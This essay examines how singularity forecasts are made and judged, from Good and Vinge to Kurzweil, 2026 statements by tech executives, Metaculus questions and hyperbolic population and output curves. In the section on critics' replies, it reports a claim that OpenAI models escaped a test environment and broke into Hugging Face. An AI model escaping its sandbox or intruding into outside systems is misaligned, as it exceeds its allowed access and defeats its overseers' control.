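# How forecasts of a technological singularity are made, promoted and judged

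## What a singularity forecast claims and where the idea came from

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for people to follow or predict. The term comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula goes to infinity or stops giving a usable answer. In most present-day versions of the idea, artificial intelligence becomes able to do the work of the people who design machines, progress speeds up, and nobody can say much about what follows. A singularity forecast gives a date or range of dates for this. Mathematicians, novelists, inventors and heads of companies have made such forecasts for more than sixty years, though they have not all predicted the same thing.

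### Terms that forecasts run together

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and some are deliberately loose. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the debate from Georgetown University's government department, defines AGI only as AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term refers to AI's effects, whereas AGI refers to its abilities, so either could come without the other. A collection of narrow systems might transform an economy even if none of them could do everything a person can, and an AGI might have little economic effect if it cost more to run than the staff it could replace.

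Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which are then better at developing their successors. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good expected machines able to design better machines to produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would leave people far behind. Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI may improve the next while further improvements become harder to find, and whether progress speeds up or fades out depends on which effect is larger.

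AGI could therefore arrive without a singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote in their opening lines that people may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards. These two claims need separate evidence, because a good case for AGI by some year doesn't show how fast AI would advance after that.

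### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's dates

Accounts of the idea usually start with one sentence in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The sentence gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines, and it is Ulam's paraphrase rather than a quotation. Much of the remark's weight comes from von Neumann's name, and Ulam also described his record as a forecaster. He wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct", but that von Neumann also mistakenly thought another calamity was extremely likely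 almost immediately after the war.

Fisher and Severini trace the idea of runaway acceleration to the American historian Henry Adams, who based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended it to thought. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

The mechanism came from Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

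Good's argument starts with a machine that is, by definition, already better than every human designer, so it skips the hardest part. It also doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to build. Good did try to explain how the first ultraintelligent machine might be built. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that nobody need bother to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support this, and he called the whole work speculative and declined to apologise for it. He was bolder about the date, predicting that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the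 twentieth century, but no machine that met his definition appeared in that time.

The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the resulting barrier to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his complaint was that this barrier kept science-fiction writers from extrapolating realistically to an interstellar future. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling" at the subject.

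Ten years later he added dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen: computers could become "awake", large networks could wake up together with their users, interfaces could become so close that their users count as superhuman, or the human mind could be improved biologically. The runaway would follow, but he was vague about when.

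As of October 2026, Vinge's window has a little over four years left, so nobody can yet mark the forecast right or wrong. But in the abstract he predicted the technological means for superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023. He gave calendar years in the body of the paper to avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, after the writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years.

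His ground for the dates was largely the steady improvement of computer hardware, and the paper itself contains the material for doubting that ground. He reports a 1992 workshop at which the participants disagreed about the power of the brain. A minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority put parity ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case the shortfall might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years (a rate chosen here for illustration), a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, so the same trend line gives 2012 or 2058. Vinge conceded that in the second case the singularity might never come. The hardware curves would level off first, in the early 2000s, because people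 would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would be left with some very powerful machines that never "wake up". In 2007 he gave a whole talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, turned the idea into a general law of history. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. He derives them from curves of computing power. As Fisher and Severini explain his "Law of Accelerating Returns", any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. A new technology takes over as the old one flattens, each S-curve is steeper than the last, and together the curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil applies this law to developments from the first chemical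 structures after the Big Bang to the fusion of human and machine intelligence.

| Who | What would happen | By when | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported in 1958 | Human affairs could not continue in their known form | No date | The ever faster progress of technology |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, then an intelligence explosion | More probable than not before the end of the twentieth century | Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity |
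| Vinge, 1983 | Intelligences greater than human, and a future nobody can see into | "Soon" | A conviction that the outcome was surer than the route to it |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, then runaway progress | Between 2005 and 2030 | Largely the trend in computer hardware |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI, then the fusion of human and machine intelligence | 2029 and 2045 | Exponential growth in computing, extended to technology as a whole |

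### Three meanings of one word

Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Three meanings matter most for judging forecasts.

One is accelerating change, which Ulam's sentence describes. Kurzweil's law also belongs mainly here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and his remark fits here too because he described one continuing exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity. Its shape gives no reason to pick one year as the singularity, so a forecaster who names a year must base it on something else.

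Another meaning is a future that can't be predicted, a problem Vinge and his fellow novelists ran into. Vinge thought superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable, and he called them the essence of the singularity. Without them, he thought, people would only get a glut of technical riches. He also doubted that speed alone was what mattered. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast might never reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of "doggy living".

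The last is Good's: machines that improve machines.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. Decades of cheaper and faster chips are good evidence of accelerating change in chips, but they do not show that a computer can design a better computer. Vinge needed a further premise about brains to argue from faster hardware to machine intelligence. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up, that would be direct evidence of self-improvement. But clinical trials and growing seasons could still hold medicine and farming to their old pace, in which case there would be no general acceleration.

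Unpredictability is the hardest of the three to find evidence for. A forecaster who cannot picture life after 2045 has shown a limit of their own imagination, and people have failed to foresee plenty of ordinary decades. Superhuman intelligence might not make the future completely unpredictable. One contributor to an online debate, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, argued that people could expect to draw some simple conclusions about how posthuman minds would behave without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

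The meanings can also conflict, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Good's view implies that the curves should bend sharply upwards at that point, while Vinge's implies that nobody can justify drawing them any further. A book or speech that cites all three men for support is therefore relying on people who disagree with each other.

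### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini argue that the debate has gone on for so long with so little movement because it is only partly about AI, and much of it concerns beliefs about history and technological change. They set aside whether AGI would be good or bad for people and ask why people believe it will transform society at all.

Fisher and Severini sort the disputants into two camps. One camp, the "transformationalists", holds that AGI is coming and will change society. Strong transformationalists, among whom they count Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman, consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the outcome depend on two conditions he thought probable but not guaranteed: that present trends continue and that superintelligence proves technically feasible.

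Skeptics of singularity forecasts have little in common except their disbelief. The milder skeptics accept fitting curves to long stretches of history but disagree about which curve to use. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that what looks exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Stronger skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range forecasts of technology are either meaningless or not worth prioritizing. The economist Daron Acemoglu is close to this view and limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

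On this account, the camps disagree on three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and people would recognise it, over what span of time it is sensible to forecast technology at all, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini describe three possible scenarios for the last question. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity. A transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three questions, and a strong transformationalist needs to be certain of those answers.

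The sorting is useful because it shows that a sceptic's claim that growth will level off at a certain point is as much an assumption as an enthusiast's claim that it will never stop. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, though he called the number notional rather than scientific. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, the figure for the United States was about 92 percent.

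Fisher and Severini go too far in their larger conclusion that the three questions lie beyond scientific proof. Whether innovations outpace bottlenecks is partly measurable, and they cite one such measurement. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research productivity, the progress a given research effort yields, may be halving about every 13 years. That result counts against the assumption that progress accelerates by itself, but it covers research done by people, so it cannot settle what happens if machines take over the work. The heavy burden of proof that Fisher and Severini assign to transformationalists also falls more on Kurzweil, whose forecast depends on history having followed one pattern since the Big Bang, than on Good, who only made a claim about what a sufficiently clever machine could do next.

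### What can hold a forecast up

A forecast that gives a date needs at least one of four kinds of support, and many forecasts combine them. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and turned to surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts had absorbed those same arguments, and that their opinions therefore reflected the old trend lines.

- A trend: some measured quantity, such as computing power, has grown in a regular way, and the forecaster extends the line.
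- A causal model: the forecaster sets out the steps by which one development would bring about the next, as Good did.
- Expert opinion: people who work in or study the field say what they expect, usually in answer to a survey.
- The forecaster's reputation: the person speaking has been right before, or has built something impressive.

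## Restating a forecast so that it can be checked

Readers need to know what a forecast claims before they can judge the support for it. In 2026 Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI all announced that the singularity had begun or was close, but none of them said what would prove him wrong. A reader can partly fix this by restating the forecast and marking what is missing.

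### Six items to write down

- The event: what the forecaster expects to happen, in words other than "singularity" or "AGI". Without it, two people can agree on a forecast while expecting different things.
- The threshold: how much of it has to happen. AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, so a forecaster who sets no threshold can claim success whenever it suits.
- The date: the last day on which the event would still count. A forecast with no date can be late forever but never wrong.
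- The probability: a number. "May" can mean 5 percent or 60 percent, and nobody can score it or compare it with another forecast.
- The conditions: what the forecaster takes for granted, such as a steady supply of chips. If these go unstated, the forecaster can later blame a failure on anything that went differently.
- The resolution criterion: a rule, fixed in advance, about who decides whether the forecast came true and from what data. Without it, people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about who was right.

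A forecast depends on conditions that are easy to forget. For example, a forecast for 2030 that assumes nobody will slow AI development is different from one that allows for a slowdown. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development.

Even a forecast with a date can lack most of the items on the list. In PPC Land's summary of his remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk projected that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. LatestLY quoted him as saying "we might have" the first kind of AI by the end of the year. PPC Land's summary left out the "might", so 2026 looks like his forecast when he had only called it possible.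 His forecast should therefore be checked against 2027.

The threshold is a bigger problem. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes two University of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They note that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, nobody could tell when an AI had become "smarter than any human" without a list of tasks, and Musk didn't give one.

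### What three executives said in 2026

On the Moonshots podcast in early January, Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and compared it to an event horizon, the edge of a black hole, from which nothing can return, as LaPresse (2026) reported. He also called 2026 "the year of the Singularity", as quoted in Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026). At the end of January, reacting to a social network for AI bots, he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity". He repeated this about a week later and added that AI is "already superhuman at many things", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The addition doesn't narrow the claim much, because even a pocket calculator is superhuman at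 arithmetic. The event horizon comparison could have led to a testable claim if Musk had named what people can no longer undo.

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He chose the line deliberately, he told the reporter in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026). "Foothills" suggests that the singularity is still ahead, yet in the same interview he said he interprets "singularity" to mean "the era that we're in". At an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described in June, he said that ten years from now people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. This dates the realisation to roughly 2036, but he didn't say what would bring it about.

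In an episode of the Relentless podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He did not define the word in the passage that news outlets quoted, and journalists supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took it to mean AI that surpasses humans. The Week described it as a point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. These are three different events, so a reader's view of whether Altman was right could depend on which outlet they read.

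### Altman's essay claims less

Thirteen months earlier, Altman had opened *The Gentle Singularity* as boldly as he spoke on the podcast: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he then explained that he meant researchers using AI tools to build better AI. He conceded that this isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Kahn (2025) pointed out at the time, in *Past the event horizon?*, that people in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, whereas Altman was describing people who do research faster with AI's help.

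Altman also writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along a smooth curve. If so, someone could have said "we are in the singularity" in 2020 and could say it again in 2040, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

Altman expected that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction apart from the "may" and the question of what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task. The forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. Shivam reports that in July Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades. On an ordinary reading that is a novel insight, but a stricter reader could object that people took part,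 and Altman never said whether that would matter.

His forecast for the 2030s is much weaker, because almost any decade would fit both of its claims. He first writes that "in the most important ways" the decade may not be wildly different, since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In the next paragraph he writes that in other very important ways it will probably be wildly different from any earlier time.

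Altman may have become more confident between June 2025 and July 2026, when AI systems improved a great deal. But in June 2026 he was still saying that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That fits the essay better than the podcast, so restating the essay would better capture what he expects.

### How critics answered

That June remark comes from a reply by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam collected their answers. Russell said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

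Nick Bostrom, who was less dismissive, compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where someone can cross the event horizon without noticing any change around them. If the comparison holds, nobody can check a claim that we have crossed into the singularity when the claim is made. His other point is easier to test. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from their work. He said using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

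James Barrat, an author who has long warned about advanced AI, was the only one of them to agree with Altman. He agreed because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that month and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which he took as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Both men used the word "singularity", but they agreed on little else, since Altman had called the singularity "hugely positive".

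Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. This is slightly unfair to Hassabis, who did describe it as "the era that we're in", though that is unusable as a definition. Marcus tries several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He argues that people can still switch AI off, that they haven't merged with it through brain implants as Kurzweil expected, and that they can still see some way into the future. To test Good's definition, he uses ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and judges that current AI can do at most two of them.

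Marcus's weakest evidence is that some employers have rehired staff after boasting that AI had replaced them. That concerns how well AI does particular jobs, and it would be compatible with AI rapidly improving itself inside a laboratory. He also forecasts that if there is ever a single moment that people will call the singularity, it won't come this decade. His forecast has a date but, like Altman's, it needs a probability and a definition of the moment.

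### Three claims that someone could check

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend extracting a falsifiable claim from a vague or philosophical one, even if the person who made it might disown the result. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain mathematical sentence that refers to itself. Nobody can test that directly, but people can test the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. Armstrong and colleagues aim for the most reasonable version of a claim that could turn out false, and warn against making an opponent's claim sillier or an ally's easier to defend.

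"We are in the singularity" can be restated as at least three checkable claims. The numbers below are illustrative, and forecasters can substitute their own.

**AI designs its successor without people.** A usable version would be that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will have designed and trained a more capable system, which will then have done the same, with no person choosing the research goals, writing the code or judging the results. The second generation matters because Good's argument depends on repetition. Outside evaluators could settle the claim by inspecting the full records of both training runs and comparing the systems on tests new to all of them. The industry had not reached this point in August 2026, when, Axios reported, people still selected research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

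The wording of a forecast has to settle whether partial cases count. Kahn describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune. It repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that work. Over 80 generations, its score on a common programming test rose from 20 to 50 percent, but it changed only the code around its language model, not the model itself. If the forecast is that an AI will design its successor, a forecaster could say this happened in 2025, unless the wording requires a newly trained model.

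**AI causes a sustained acceleration of AI research.** A forecaster might claim that, for at least two years, AI will make AI research advance at least three times as fast as it would have without AI. The pace without AI is hard to estimate because companies have also been hiring people and buying chips. To settle the claim, researchers would need a fixed measure of progress, such as the computing power required to reach a given test score. They would also need a way to separate AI's contribution, ideally by comparing similar teams with and without AI tools. The claim would fail if the pace jumped but fell back within two years.

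Release dates would be a poor substitute. Shivam cites figures in which the gaps between releases of Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to 186 and then 73, and averaged about 60 days in 2026. But a company decides what to call a new version, so it could halve the gap between releases by halving the improvement in each one. There is better evidence on AI's contribution to AI research, though it is harder to interpret.

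**World output grows at an unprecedented rate.** A checkable version is that world output, after inflation, will grow by at least 15 percent in each of two consecutive years before 2040. In recent decades it has grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles the economy in roughly 23 years. At 15 percent it would double in five. Anyone could check the claim against the World Bank's annual figures, and requiring two years excludes a brief rebound from a slump. Growth had not come close to this rate by October 2026.

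The economic claim could remain false for years after the other two came true because, as Axios notes, companies would still have to redesign how they work and people would have to decide when to trust the systems.

### A bet with rules

Kurzweil has made one forecast that comes close to meeting the whole checklist. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Each man staked $10,000, and the winner's chosen charity gets the $20,000. They made the bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future.

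*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) treats Kurzweil's sentence that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" as ready to check without rewording. The two people who bet on this forecast evidently disagreed, because they wrote detailed rules for the test. Each of three judges interviews each of four candidates, one machine and three people, for two hours. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A three-person committee, which includes each bettor or his nominee, oversees the test.

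In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a persona. Many people would count that as passing the Turing test, but it doesn't win Kurzweil his bet, because each judge has to interview his machine for two hours.

No machine is known to have passed under the bet's rules, and Kapor has to wait until the deadline to win. Because the stakes are equal, Kurzweil presumably thinks his chance of winning is better than even, and Kapor thinks it is worse. The outcome also depends on somebody staging the test, so a machine that could pass might never take it.

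### One label, two dates

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. On 26 July 2026 the forecasts for the two questions were about four years apart, with roughly 1,800 forecasters on one and 1,900 on the other. Each question requires a single system to meet all of its conditions.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
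|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, from a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Exams | 90 percent on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, and a score at the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75 percent in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90 percent on average |
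| Other skills | Explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Forecast | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The two groups of forecasters are not identical, but they use the same site and are about the same size, so most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The model car is a likely cause, since only the question that includes it requires skill with physical objects. All of a question's conditions must be met, so the slowest one sets the date, however easy the exams become. A journalist could accurately report either 2028 or 2032 as the Metaculus forecast for general AI.

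### Sorting forecasts by type and method

Once the claim is clear, the scheme that Armstrong and colleagues proposed in 2014 helps show what evidence could count against it. They divide predictions into four types. Timeline and outcome predictions give dates for milestones. Scenarios are conditional predictions, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a particular route will work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers obstacles to AI and claims about the field as a whole, including arguments that AI is impossible.

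A prediction's type affects when it can fail. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine was a timeline prediction, and it failed. His intelligence explosion is a scenario, which nobody can test until such a machine exists. The missed date is therefore a reason to doubt Good's sense of timing, but only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish six methods of prediction, each of which calls for a different question.

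- Causal model: are the assumptions about the causes true?
- Non-causal model, meaning a trend such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip): why should the pattern continue?
- Outside view, which groups similar cases and expects the new one to behave like the rest: does it belong with them?
- Philosophical argument, which reasons from general principles: what does it rule out that anyone could observe?
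- Expert judgement: are experts any good at this kind of question?
- Non-expert judgement, which includes the opinions of distinguished people outside their own field: why should they know better than anyone else?

Patterns are the hardest of these to test, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law seems likely to have held in most versions of modern industrial civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast does worse on this test because it rests on the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, and a different climate or less coal in Europe could have moved those dates considerably.

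Altman's podcast remark is an outcome prediction about the present, and it rests on judgement, though it is less clear whether that judgement counts as expert. Armstrong and colleagues list chief executives among those who will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, but Altman runs an AI company and sees systems before the public does. He also has a financial interest in what people believe about them.

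Kurzweil combines several forecasting methods. He takes the outside view by grouping biological evolution, technology and computing in one class. He also relies on Moore's law, a non-causal model, and adds a causal model to date the singularity. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the argument as a whole rests mainly on Kurzweil's own expertise. A reader who finds the chart of computing power convincing has therefore accepted only one part of the argument.

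## Testing dates drawn from population and economic growth curves

Some forecasters calculate a singularity date by fitting a curve to estimates of world population or economic output over thousands of years and finding the year in which the curve reaches infinity. Because population and output cannot become infinite, the old pattern has to break by that date, whether through an explosion of growth, a collapse or a slowdown. These forecasts are specific enough to check, and the best-known one is for 13 November 2026.

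### Why some curves have an end date

An exponential curve never reaches infinity because its percentage growth rate stays the same. It follows the equation dN/dt = rN, where N is the size of a population, dN/dt is its growth per year and r is a constant. The solution, N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size, is finite for every year t.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the population gets larger. The simplest case is a growth rate proportional to N, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate:

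dN/dt = kN²

Dividing by N² and integrating from time zero gives 1/N₀ − 1/N = kt, which rearranges to

N = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t)

As t approaches 1/(kN₀), the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. This happens in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, so infinitely many doublings take only 200 years in total.

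More generally, suppose dN/dt = aN^(1+B), with a positive, so that the growth rate is aN^B. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but for any positive B, N reaches infinity at the finite time t = 1/(aBN₀^B), where N₀ is the value of N at t = 0. With a smaller positive B, the doubling times still shorten, but more gradually. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before when B = 1, and about 68 percent as long when B = 0.55.

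A growth rate can also rise without implying an end date. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), world growth rises from 2.07 percent a year to 18 percent by 2045 and then stays there. Output would then double about every four years but remain finite in every year. A forecaster who gives a date for infinite output has assumed that the growth rate will keep rising with output until that date.

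### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They argued that the human population's growth rate may rise with its numbers, because people communicate and a larger population can form a larger coalition against nature. Biologists commonly assume instead that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle.

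They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. They arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The root-mean-square gap between the estimates and the curve, a kind of average error, was about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the kN² case. The day comes from the figure 2026.87, since 87 percent of the way through 2026 is 13 November, a Friday. But the stated margin was 5.5 years either way, and as the researcher David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, they evidently chose the day tongue in cheek.

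The formula also gives a growth rate for each year, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

| Start of year | Population on the formula | Growth rate on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5 percent a year |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 2.1 percent |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 3.0 percent |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 5.9 percent |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 53 percent |

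The actual population in 2025 was about 8.2 billion, less than a tenth of the formula's figure.

For more than thirty years, though, the forecast did well. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still above the forecast curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) has population falling below the curve from around 1993, so the two accounts differ by about a year.

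World population growth fell below the rate the formula required at least 13 years before anyone could see the difference in population totals. According to Roodman, growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required it to reach 2.1 percent in about 1980 and keep climbing, so actual growth was below the required rate by 1980 at the latest.

Such a good fit to the past did not protect the forecast because the formula projected so much growth in so little time. Von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out that they were extending their data by only 4 percent, but this is true only of the time covered. In their formula, population doubles just under five times between the year 1 and 1960, and then five more times in the next 65 years.

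The 7 percent error is also relative to the estimates they had collected, not to the true population, which nobody had counted for most of the period. Their formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate, which *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses, is 231 million.

The larger problem is that fitting a curve to past growth cannot show whether the cause of that growth will last. Roodman writes that through most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep led to larger populations but little improvement in living standards. In the last century or so, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

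Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a cut of about that size. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult and would need a deliberate control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat". Their article was partly a warning, so they might have been pleased to see the curve fail. But anyone who had used the curve to predict the population would have been badly wrong.

### From population to output

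Henry Adams's coal-based "Law of Acceleration", which Fisher and Severini date to 1904, has a mathematical gap. Coal extraction that doubles at fixed intervals grows only exponentially, so it never reaches infinity at a finite date. To reach infinity by 2025, Adams needed the intervals between doublings to keep shrinking.

Later writers replaced population with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman credits Robin Hanson as the first to study output over such a long period, using figures mainly from the economic historian Brad DeLong. Hanson (2000) began by asking whether the very long history of growth could justify the high American share prices of the time.

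Hanson described history as a series of exponential growth modes separated by sudden jumps, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He forecast the next jump from the timing and size of these two, which is very little to base a forecast on. Roodman, replying to a critic of such models, quotes Hanson's conclusion that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century", and reports that Hanson expected the economy to double every few days or weeks after the next jump. Hanson's dates have also varied with his method. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) analysed the supply of investment capital and put the change roughly a century and a half away.

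Roodman went back to a single curve but added chance. His figures for world output run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He gets the first by multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 dollars. In his model, growth depends on the size of the economy, as in the aN^B formula, but random shocks also push output up or down, and each shock affects everything that follows, as the Black Death did. His best estimate of B is about 0.55.

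He then simulated 10,000 possible futures starting from 2019. The median year in which output goes to infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance that it never happens is 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe that number as a statement about the world, because it leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. He takes the result as a sign that human history is unstable and could end in a boom or a crash. (A reader may also come across Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. It is the technical paper from 2020 posted again, with the same median year, and not a new estimate.)

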